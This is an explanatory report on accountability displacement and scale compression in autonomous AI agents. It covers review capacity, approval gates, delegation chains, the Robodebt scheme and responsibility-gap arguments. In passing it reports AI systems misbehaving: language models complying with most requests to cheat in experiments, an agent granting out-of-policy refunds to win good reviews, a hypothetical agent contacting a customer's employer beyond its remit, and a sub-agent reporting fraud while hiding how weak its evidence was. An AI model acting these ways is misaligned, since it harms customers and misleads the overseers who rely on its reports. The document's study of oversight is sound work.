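# Accountability displacement and scale compression: two governance risks of autonomous AI systems

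## What accountability displacement and scale compression mean

Accountability displacement and scale compression are two ways the governance of an autonomous AI system can fail. Accountability displacement occurs when responsibility for a decision moves away from any identifiable person. Scale compression occurs when a system makes many decisions in less time than people would need to review them. Both become likely when an organisation lets software act on its behalf, for instance by paying out money or changing records. Earlier software only advised an employee, who then acted.

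Two invented cases show the difference. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI system to accept or refuse applications for flats, perhaps a dozen a week. The system refuses a nurse with a steady income, and the nurse asks why. The branch says the system decides, and the company that sold the system says the branch chose the criteria. The manager who chose them left in the spring, and nobody took over. This is accountability displacement, because several people had a part in the decision but none of them has to explain it or will suffer anything if it was wrong. The system's speed did not cause the problem, since one employee could have read a dozen applications in a morning.

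As an example of scale compression, suppose a doctor falls ill and the clinic's receptionist tells an AI system to rebook the patients. It moves 300 appointments in four minutes. Everyone at the clinic knows who gave the instruction, and the receptionist will have to answer for it if an urgent scan is booked for the wrong month. But checking each new appointment takes about a minute, so checking them all would take about five hours, and the text messages to patients have already gone out.

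The second problem predates today's AI. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Nobody can review individual trades at that speed.

### Agents, developers and deployers

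An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human direction by taking actions through software tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal employees, contrasts generative AI, which produces text or images on request and may describe what should be done, with agents, which can attempt to do it.

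Some agents can also create other agents and hand them parts of the job. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), warns that the people running such a system may not see all of these handovers. A delegation chain is the sequence in which a person instructs an agent, which may then instruct other agents.

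Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an agent and another, the deployer, uses it. One company can do both, but often the deployer has bought or rented the agent. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside provider typically designs and trains general-purpose models, so the organisation using the model can no longer fully inspect or control it. If a public body's system then produces a bad result, it is unclear whether the official who relied on it, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it should answer for that result.

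People can supervise an agent in two basic ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, and the point where the agent has to stop and wait is called an approval gate. With a human on the loop, actions take effect unless a person steps in. The Canadian guide illustrates the difference with the example of scheduling a meeting, although it uses only the term "human in the loop". An agent that finds a time and drafts the invitation for approval has a human in the loop. A more autonomous agent schedules the meeting itself, logs what it did and notifies the user, who is on the loop if there is still time to cancel. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both mandatory approval for decision steps and live monitoring with the power to interrupt.

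The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a person in the loop goes to lunch, the invitations wait, whereas with a person on the loop, the system sends them anyway. A shortage of reviewers therefore creates a queue in the first case and unreviewed actions in the second. Even an approval gate does not guarantee a real check, because a person may click "approve" out of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable before.

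### The refund agent

The numbers from here on come from an invented example. An online retailer deploys an agent to handle refund claims, using a model that another company developed. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and either pays or refuses. It decides 6,000 claims an hour. The retailer has 20 staff to check those decisions. Each of them needs 3 minutes per claim to open the order, look at the photograph of the broken item and compare the outcome with the refund policy.

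The retailer's review capacity, the number of decisions its available reviewers can properly check in an hour, is at most 400. Its coverage, the share of all decisions that a person actually checks, is less than 7 percent. "Compression" here means that in one hour the agent makes decisions that would take 300 hours to check.

The retailer may also have a named owner, in this example the head of refunds, who is designated to answer for the agent's actions and outcomes. Whether such a person exists can change independently of whether the 20 staff can keep up.

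### Accountability and its neighbours

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union had the "accountability deficits" that critics complained of, but found the word "accountability" too loosely defined. Writers were using it to mean transparency, efficiency, fairness and good conduct in general. Bovens narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

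Scholars disagree about the last condition, that the actor may face consequences. Some think reporting, explaining and debating are enough, but Bovens held that an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

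Because of this condition, accountability in this report always means the position of a person or organisation. The refund agent can fluently explain to a customer why it refused the claim and answer follow-up questions, but nothing happens to it if the answers are bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) concludes that attributing accountability to an agent eliminates accountability. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a dissenting proposal from philosophy, by Floridi and Sanders, to treat artificial agents as moral agents at an appropriate level of abstraction. Even if that is right, it seems to leave Bovens's last condition unmet, because a customer with a grievance still has nobody on whom to impose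 consequences.

Moral responsibility differs from accountability because it depends on blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Someone can be accountable without being to blame. The paper mentions people designated to answer for a harm because of their wealth, their ability to explain it or their place in the hierarchy. The head of refunds might have to explain a wrongful refusal to the board, and might lose a bonus over it, without being at fault.

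Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a situation in which harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Accountability displacement includes such gaps, but it also covers cases where someone could fairly be blamed and the arrangement hides them, as with the letting agency's departed manager. Cooper and colleagues find both possibilities in the earlier work of Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of their paper, who worried that in a computerised society nobody would step forward after a harm, out of either genuine puzzlement or deliberate avoidance.

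Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or bear a penalty under the law. It is easily confused with accountability. The Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* entry, for example, defines its subject as assigning responsibility for bad outcomes to "liable parties". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that an exclusive focus on liability overlooks other useful parts of responsibility, including answerability. In the refund case, for instance, the retailer could settle a customer's legal claim through its insurer without anyone explaining the refusal. Much accountability also happens outside the courts, which are only one of at least five kinds of forum in Bovens's scheme, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones.

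Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what happened. The Canadian guide uses a related term, "auditability", for the ability to trace, review and verify an agent's outputs and actions from time-stamped records. Such records are close to indispensable, since a forum can ask few useful questions if it cannot find out what happened. But a log can show that the agent refused a claim at 14:07 after reading two order records without showing who owes the customer an explanation. Bovens made the same point about open government, which supplies information without necessarily putting anyone under scrutiny by a particular forum. The definition used by Rystrøm and colleagues requires that public action be attributable to a responsible actor and that this actor be answerable for it. A retailer with excellent logs but no named owner for the agent meets neither requirement, because its records lead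 back only to a piece of software.

### Where the two phrases come from

"Accountability displacement" and "scale compression" are descriptive labels for risks that regulators describe in other words. Neither is an established term in law or scholarship. The Canadian guide uses neither phrase, while the Five Eyes agencies write of "accountability risks" and of processes that can outpace human monitoring.

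The term "accountability displacement" has a fairly clear precursor in work by Cooper and colleagues, who write that when software takes over work from groups of people, "accountability could be displaced along with human actors who are its bearers". On this view, accountability was attached to whoever did the job. A claims clerk who refused a refund, for example, could be identified and had a supervisor. An organisation that replaces the clerk with software loses that way of holding someone accountable, perhaps without noticing, and has to create another one deliberately. Cooper and colleagues were writing about machine learning in general and building on a 1996 essay by Nissenbaum, so the worry long predates AI agents.

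Existing work describes ideas close to scale compression, but none that match it exactly. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) describes a "gap between system speed and oversight speed". Both ideas are broader than scale compression. The Stanford piece opens with fabricated scientific papers, which strain the habits of a whole profession, and *Delegation Without Living Governance* discusses rules that are two years out of date by the time an agent acts. Scale compression is easier to measure because it compares a number of decisions with the hours people would need to check them.

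Some writers treat the two problems as one. An August 2026 article on AIhub uses "accountability vacuum" for a condition in which an AI system's capacity to act outpaces the means of attributing responsibility and remedying harm. The causes it lists include both distributed causation, meaning that no single actor controlled every link in the chain, and the speed at which autonomous systems act. The two problems often occur together, but a single name makes it harder to see that either can occur without the other and that fixing one may not help with the other.

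### Why the two risks are distinct

*The Accountability Horizon* helps distinguish the two risks. It argues that every accountability framework from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act assumes that any consequential outcome has at least one identifiable agent who was involved enough in causing it and knew enough about what was going on ("epistemic access"). Accountability displacement means that no such person can be identified, whereas scale compression can leave the person identifiable but without enough knowledge.

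The refund agent could pose either risk without the other. If it handled only 400 claims an hour, the 20 staff could in principle check every decision. But if the retailer had no named owner for the agent, a customer with a wrongly refused claim might fare no better than the nurse did. The staff compare outcomes with a policy they did not write, and the model's developer has never heard of the customer. If the agent instead handled the full 6,000 claims an hour and the head of refunds was put in charge in writing, with the board's approval, the customer would know whom to ask, but at least 5,600 decisions an hour would still take effect without anyone having looked at them.

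Bovens's distinction between accountability and control explains why one remedy does not provide both. Control covers every means of directing conduct, including orders and limits that apply beforehand. Accountability is the part of control that requires someone to explain their conduct afterwards. An approval gate can stop a bad refund, but it does not settle who answers for one that gets through. Naming an owner settles who answers, but it does not add reviewers.

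The two risks also differ in how new they are. In 2007, Bovens was already writing about "orphaned decisions" in large public organisations, where so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to extend to AI agents the controls they already use on imperfect employees, such as audit trails and separate people to initiate and approve a payment. It counts machine speed among the new difficulties, because it saturates oversight designed around human-paced escalation. The Flash Crash suggests that the speed itself is not entirely new, but the same mismatch between machine speed and human oversight can now occur in an ordinary refunds department.

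The two risks are distinct but connected. The head of refunds is accountable for the unchecked claims by Bovens's test, because the board can demand an explanation and dismiss them if it is poor. But the honest explanation for any particular refusal may be that the agent decided it and no one checked. The head of refunds can defend the policy, the choice of agent and the number of staff, but will have to read the log, like anyone else, to find out what happened with the kettle claim.

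## How responsibility moves away from identifiable people

Suppose the refusal of the kettle claim was wrong, and the customer asks who decided it. Attempts to identify whoever was responsible can fail in at least five ways, some of which can happen without AI.

### Many contributors

Bovens's "orphaned decisions", which too many people have handled, are an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Each contribution may look harmless. At the retailer, one employee wrote the refund policy, another chose the old claims for testing the agent, a third decided how blurred a photograph could be before the agent rejected it, and a manager approved the launch. None of them decided that the system should refuse a valid claim because the customer's cheap phone took a blurred photograph, but their combined choices had that result.

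*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a philosophy and law handbook, uses the Herald of Free Enterprise to illustrate the problem. The ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member responsible for the doors had gone to sleep and left them open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights to warn the captain. The chapter treats this as a problem of knowledge, because several people were responsible and it was hard to establish who they were and how much each had to answer for.

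When many people contribute to a harm, an inquiry can often establish who was responsible if it has investigators, witnesses and enough time, but nobody holds an inquiry into a minor error. If an agent handles 6,000 claims an hour and gets even 1 percent wrong, it makes 60 mistakes an hour, each too small to justify tracing it back through the people who contributed. Responsibility shared among many people can therefore be harder to trace for small, frequent harms than for a disaster.

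### The split between developer, vendor and deployer

Tracing a decision becomes harder when the contributors work for different companies. Suppose the retailer bought its agent from a vendor that built it on a developer's general-purpose model. The retailer cannot inspect the model, and the developer knows nothing about the customer. The vendor, which wrote the instructions connecting the model to the refund policy, attributes the outcome to how the retailer configured the product. All three companies can truthfully describe the limits of their own part and still leave the refusal unexplained. The head of refunds can order a colleague to explain a decision but can only ask a supplier, so the search for a responsible person stops at the company boundary.

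Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, point out that autonomy gives suppliers an additional defence. Developers and service providers can say that the agent acted by itself, at the user's request. Their example is a travel assistant that books a non-refundable flight or a hotel in a dangerous neighbourhood. The traveller asked for a holiday and saw none of the reasoning behind the bookings, but may still take the blame for them. (Employees who review an agent's decisions can find themselves in the same position.)

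Responsibility can be split in a similar way within a single company. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, each from a different product team. Fifteen described limited ownership over risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security weakness. The other team did not prioritise fixing it, so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. Another developer promised to make the agent as reproducible as possible, but said that responsibility beyond that point was "basically" the organisation's, which leaves open who within the organisation is responsible.

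### Delegation chains and sub-agents

A delegation chain starts with a person's instruction and can end with an action that the person never considered. For example, the refund agent might pass the photograph of the broken kettle to a second agent, which assesses damage. The second agent sends the picture to a third, which checks whether it appears elsewhere online and finds a similar one in an old product review. The second agent then reports "probable fraud" without mentioning how weak the match was, and the refund agent refuses the claim.

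The head of refunds authorised the refusal of fraudulent claims, but no person decided that a similar photograph counts as evidence of fraud. That interpretation arose at a handover between two pieces of software, so even a complete log would contain no human decision on the point in dispute.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers, eight of whom raised unclear accountability for agents' actions as a risk. One described "a multi-agent system built by different teams and aggregated", which made it difficult to pinpoint responsibility when an action failed. Sixteen developers worried that nobody could properly explain or trace what an agent had done. The developers disagreed even about the simple case of one employee using one agent. One called the agent "just a tool" and thought the employee was to blame if it worked badly. Another did not want a company to fire an employee for an agent's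 mistake.

The interviews show that some people who build agents for a living cannot say who would be accountable for those agents, but the figure of eight does not measure how common this problem is. All the developers worked for one company, and each chose three principles to discuss from a list that included accountability. A developer who chose privacy, fairness and safety might never have discussed accountability.

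### Agents whose owner has left or never existed

Responsibility can also disappear through ordinary staff turnover. For example, an employee might set up an agent to chase late deliveries, give it access to the customer database and then move to another company. The agent keeps working without any failures, so nothing prompts the employee's former colleagues to ask who looks after it. When it sends a customer's address to the wrong courier, perhaps a year later, nobody has been responsible for it since the employee left, and nobody remembers why it had access to addresses.

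In other cases, the organisation never recorded an owner for the agent. Nine of the developers in the IBM interviews thought agents were too new for organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibility structures for them. A whole department can easily come to rely on an agent that began as one person's experiment, without anyone formally taking charge of it.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case, in which an agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They also consider agents made from open-source code by contributors around the world, for which no single person may ever have been responsible. They suggest a remedy from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a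 court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court might likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

Seizure could compensate a victim if the agent has money, but the refund agent owns nothing, and seizure would not give anyone an explanation. Mukherjee and Chang also cite the objection that granting legal personhood to AI systems could help the people who deploy them evade responsibility. The proposal seems most useful when a diligent search for a human owner has failed, and it should not be used to justify a less diligent search.

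### The system as an excuse

The breaks described so far can happen through carelessness, but an organisation can also benefit from them. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or system makes the decision, the employee who deals with the public has no power to change it, and the people who could change it never hear the complaint. At the retailer, an employee on the telephone might tell the customer that "the system has declined your claim" and be unable to reverse it. The customer complains and gets an apology, but the link is broken between the employee who hears the complaint and the manager who set the rule.

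Such arrangements can be well-intentioned, since a clerk who cannot bend the rules cannot favour friends or give in to whoever shouts loudest. A fixed rule becomes an accountability sink when complaints about it cannot reach anyone with authority over it.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, sees a similar temptation for military commanders who use AI to select targets. In Filler's account, commanders keep the same authority, but confidence scores and validation steps can let them experience an attack as technically authorised and no longer as their own choice. Filler calls this a "moral car wash". It works best for people at the top, who can plead that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence while their subordinates take the blame.

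### Experiments on people who delegate

If delegation makes a choice feel less like one's own, people should be more willing to do wrong through a machine than directly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most.

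Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the task to a simple program by writing a rule for each possible roll ("if it is a 2, report a 5"), choosing one of three sets of example data to train the program, or turning a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95 percent |
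| Wrote explicit rules | about 75 percent |
| Chose training data | about 50 percent |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15 percent |

More people asked for cheating when they had to spell it out less precisely. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results among those who did.

The last row probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14 percent of people turning it at random would have been classed as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported die rolls instead of sorting participants into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The findings suggest that a manager who would never tell a clerk to refuse valid claims might tell an agent to "reduce refund costs" and leave it to work out how.

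Later experiments used written instructions, which allowed a comparison between human and machine assistants. In the die game, 390 participants wrote instructions for both. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people wanted human assistants to declare 85.0 percent of the income on average and machines to declare 82.9 percent, a small difference.

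Human and AI assistants differed much more. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have long been superseded, so these percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. Whatever the current rates, a clerk who refuses an improper order forces the manager either to drop it or to repeat it more explicitly in front of a witness, and an organisation that replaces the clerk with a compliant agent loses that witness.

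The experiments measured cheating rather than the feeling of responsibility. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people cheat without seeing themselves as cheats, but they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports on studies that looked at the feeling more directly. Its idea of a "sense of responsibility" comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas and means the habit of thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others.

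One of those studies examined what would make the driver of a self-driving car take back control. The more people trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to intervene. Most respondents accepted that they were responsible when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Intentions may differ from behaviour at the wheel, but the result suggests that people can sincerely accept responsibility for a system without being ready to act on it, which is a warning for any organisation that relies on a signed statement of responsibility.

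Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game whose players must each give up some money to prevent a loss to the whole group. Cheating at dice benefits only the person who delegates, but in the group game everyone loses if too few contribute. Whether delegation encourages selfishness may therefore depend on who gains from selfish behavior, so the die-roll results do not establish a general law.

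### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of automated decisions where it took years to find anyone answerable. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim back supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used rule-based automation, without machine learning or AI agents. As iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry into the scheme called it "extremely rigid" because it followed its coded rules until a person changed them, so nobody could plausibly blame its decisions on an unpredictable machine.

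Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme's central rule was to divide those earnings evenly across the fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging over the year would give 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The person would appear to have concealed income during the months when they had none.

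Under the older system, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves. After the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In earlier trials, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact, and the system applied averaging to those who did not. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process.

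#### Who decided what

Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits system, designed the scheme. Lawyers at another department, Social Services, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. According to the Law Society Journal, there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But Social Services did raise the need for new legislation over the following months.

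On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a document that mentioned this need. He agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March, officials had prepared a new version for the cabinet. The royal commission found that this version did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was required, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved the new version on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

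After that, ministers could say that officials had told them the scheme was lawful, and officials could say that the cabinet had approved it. The government also changed. The Australian Government's *Government Response* describes a scheme that one prime minister's government introduced, a second expanded and a third defended.

#### Why nobody stopped it

Public criticism began within months of the full launch, and several institutions could investigate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 warning and said Human Services had since changed the process to meet the concern. The royal commission found this was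 untrue. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality in the final report, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

People could also challenge their debts before a tribunal, and some won because averaging could not prove a debt existed. Human Services could have asked for an appeal or stopped averaging. Instead, it corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018, a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version.

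Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General then advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone. The judgment in a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), put the unlawful debts at at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. The New Daily (2026) reported that the court had approved a further settlement of 548.5 million dollars, and put the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion.

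Individuals faced fewer consequences. In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred some of the people involved for investigation. The chapter became public nearly two and a half years later, as Canberra Daily reported in *Revealed*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and in 2026 found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not have used key admissions from the commission's investigation.

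Robodebt combined several of the routes described above. Many people contributed, two departments each held part of the relevant knowledge, and the letters to recipients deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online. Officials' departures also played a part. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service's commissioner could inquire into the conduct of former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against them.

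There were people responsible for Robodebt, but it took an inquiry with 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents to establish what they had done, eight years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme. Some philosophers think learning systems could create a deeper problem, in which even a perfect inquiry would find nobody to blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias applied the term "responsibility gap" to learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

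1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over the course of events that led to it.
2. Nobody has this control over an autonomous learning system once it is running, because neither its makers nor its users can reliably predict or influence its decisions.
3. The system is not responsible either, since blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
4. Such systems will sometimes cause harm.
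5. Therefore, for some harms, nobody is morally responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the first. Its counterexample is a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but they knew the risk, could weigh it against their wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that people are responsible for a harm if they caused it, decided freely, and knew what might happen. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon meets all three conditions, even if they cannot predict whom it will hit.

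This seems right for the cases the chapter discusses, because the possible harms are familiar, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, and this concession is especially important for general-purpose agents. The retailer can foresee that its agent will refuse some valid claims, but it might not foresee that the agent would write to a customer's employer to verify the customer's story.

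It is often fair to say that the retailer should have known an agent with access to email might do something strange with it. But if such general knowledge satisfies the knowledge condition, anyone who deploys an agent is responsible for everything it does. The disagreement is therefore about how specific a person's foresight has to be. Experience should narrow any gap in responsibility, because after the first such email, every retailer has been warned that it can happen.

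Other replies do not dispute the premises but question what the gap consists of. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps with different causes. These concern culpability, or who deserves blame; people's ability to explain their actions to one another; whether officials answer to the public; and "active responsibility", the sense of an obligation to prevent harm. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may not close another. For instance, a court could find the right person to blame for a self-driving car's accident while other drivers went on trusting their cars so much that they did not watch the road.

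In 2025 Maximilian Kiener took nearly the opposite position to Matthias and Sparrow. He argued that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. His view fits the ferry disaster and Robodebt better than the idea of a gap does. But the abundance may not help a victim much, because if nine people are each partly responsible for a refused refund, each has a reason to wait for the other eight to respond.

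One can also accept that a gap exists but deny that it matters much. The handbook chapter notes that holding people responsible serves partly to prevent the same harm from happening again, and that a programmer can sometimes achieve this by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. Robodebt suggests a difficulty with this argument, because officials corrected individual debts whenever a tribunal told them to but left in place the rule that produced the debts. A technical repair prevents future harm only if someone with authority over the system has a reason to order it, and one of the main reasons is the prospect of having to answer for the harm.

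Filler attributes any accountability gap to an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and draws a comparison with the US Navy, where a captain is responsible for a ship's negligent collision even if asleep when it happens. The rule exists because the navy decided in advance that command and responsibility would go together, and a company could decide the same about its agents.

One objection is that this settles who is accountable but not who is to blame. The sleeping captain may have done nothing wrong that night, and it would be harsh to punish the head of refunds separately for each of 60 bad decisions an hour. Filler answers that navies do not punish leaders for every failure, but remove those who have failed to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision. The head of refunds could not have known about the kettle, but by that standard could fairly be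 required to explain why nobody tested the agent on blurred photographs before it started refusing claims.

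## How decisions come to outnumber the people who could check them

Testing might have caught the fault with blurred photographs before launch. After launch, staff can find it only if they review one of the refusals it caused, and the retailer's 20 staff can review only one claim in 15. Reviewers are scarce because, as Stanford Law School points out, an additional AI decision costs very little, while accountability for it generally requires someone to examine the particular case. An organisation can therefore make many more decisions without noticing that it has also chosen to review a smaller share of them.

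### Capacity and coverage

Two formulas describe the shortage:

review capacity = 60 × reviewers ÷ minutes per check

coverage = review capacity ÷ decisions per hour (at most 1)

At three minutes a claim, the retailer's 20 staff can review 400 claims an hour, or 6.7 percent of the hourly total of 6,000. Reviewing every claim would take 300 staff.

These figures overstate how much reviewers can check, because they leave no time for breaks, meetings or extra work on difficult claims. If each reviewer spends 45 minutes of every hour on checks, capacity falls to 300 and coverage to 5 percent.

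Stanford Law School suggests asking which parts of an institution's accountability would grow if its use of an AI system grew a hundredfold. If the retailer first tried the agent on 60 claims an hour, three reviewers could check every decision, and the trial would look well supervised. A hundredfold increase would bring the volume to 6,000 claims an hour. Hiring 17 more reviewers would probably feel like a serious commitment, but the 20 reviewers could check only 400 of those claims, or 6.7 percent.

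Managers can also raise nominal capacity by shortening the checks. At 12 seconds per claim, the 20 staff would cover every claim, but nobody can open an order, study a photograph and consult the refund policy in that time.

### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

If a person has to approve every decision, the retailer needs more reviewers than the average volume of claims would require, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. When three claims reach a reviewer at once, two have to wait, and the reviewer can't make up the delay with time spent idle earlier. The busier the reviewer is on average, the less free time there is to clear the backlog.

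The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer. Claims arrive at random around a steady average rate, and the length of a check varies at random around its own average (in technical terms, both the gaps between arrivals and the checking times follow an exponential distribution). If "load" means the share of capacity in use, the average time a claim waits before its check begins is:

mean wait = minutes per check × load ÷ (1 − load)

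| Load | Mean wait with one reviewer | Mean wait with 20 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 12 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 95 percent | 57 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 99 percent | 297 minutes | about 14 minutes |

One reviewer can check 20 claims an hour. If arrivals increase from 19 claims an hour to 19.8, the mean wait rises from about an hour to nearly five. A team of 20 has much shorter waits because each claim goes to whoever is free first, but its waits also climb steeply as the load approaches 100 percent.

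Above 100 percent, the queue keeps growing. If the refund agent needed approval for all 6,000 claims an hour, the backlog would grow by 5,600 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 44,800 customers would be waiting, and the staff would need another 112 hours to clear the backlog even if no new claims came in. Such a backlog gives a manager an obvious reason to let the agent act without approval.

### How much damage happens before a stop

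Once actions take effect without approval, the damage depends on how long a fault lasts:

wrong decisions before a stop = decisions per hour × error rate × hours to detection

At 6,000 claims an hour, with an error rate of 1 percent and two hours to detection, the agent gets 6,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 120 refunds wrong. A fault that affects every claim produces 12,000 wrong decisions in the same two hours. These totals count errors but don't measure harm, so comparing a wrongly refused refund for a kettle with a wrongly cancelled operation requires an estimate of the harm per error. The "hours to detection" must include any time people need to stop the agent after noticing the fault.

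The large fault is easier to notice. If every decision is wrong, the first reviewer to open a claim will probably see a problem. With an error rate of 1 percent, the 20 staff together would see about four bad decisions an hour, which could easily pass for ordinary mistakes. If that fault lasts 200 hours, it also causes 12,000 errors.

Some faults give nobody a reason to complain. The website Future Humanism gives a second-hand account of a customer-service agent that began granting refunds outside company policy because they brought in good reviews.

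### Shared errors and spreading errors

An organisation that makes thousands of decisions an hour usually does so by running many copies of one agent. The copies share a model and instructions, so a kind of photograph that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Their answers may still differ somewhat, because language models can respond differently to identical inputs, but this variation does not remove a shared weakness.

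Systems with the same average error rate can pose different risks. Suppose two retailers use agents that get 1 percent of claims wrong over the long run. At the first, errors are independent, so they average 60 an hour and almost always stay between 40 and 80. At the second, a rare condition, such as a change in the format of order records, makes every copy fail at once, so 99 hours pass without an error and then one hour has 6,000. Real systems fall between these extremes, but a retailer that knows only its average error rate cannot tell which one it is closer to.

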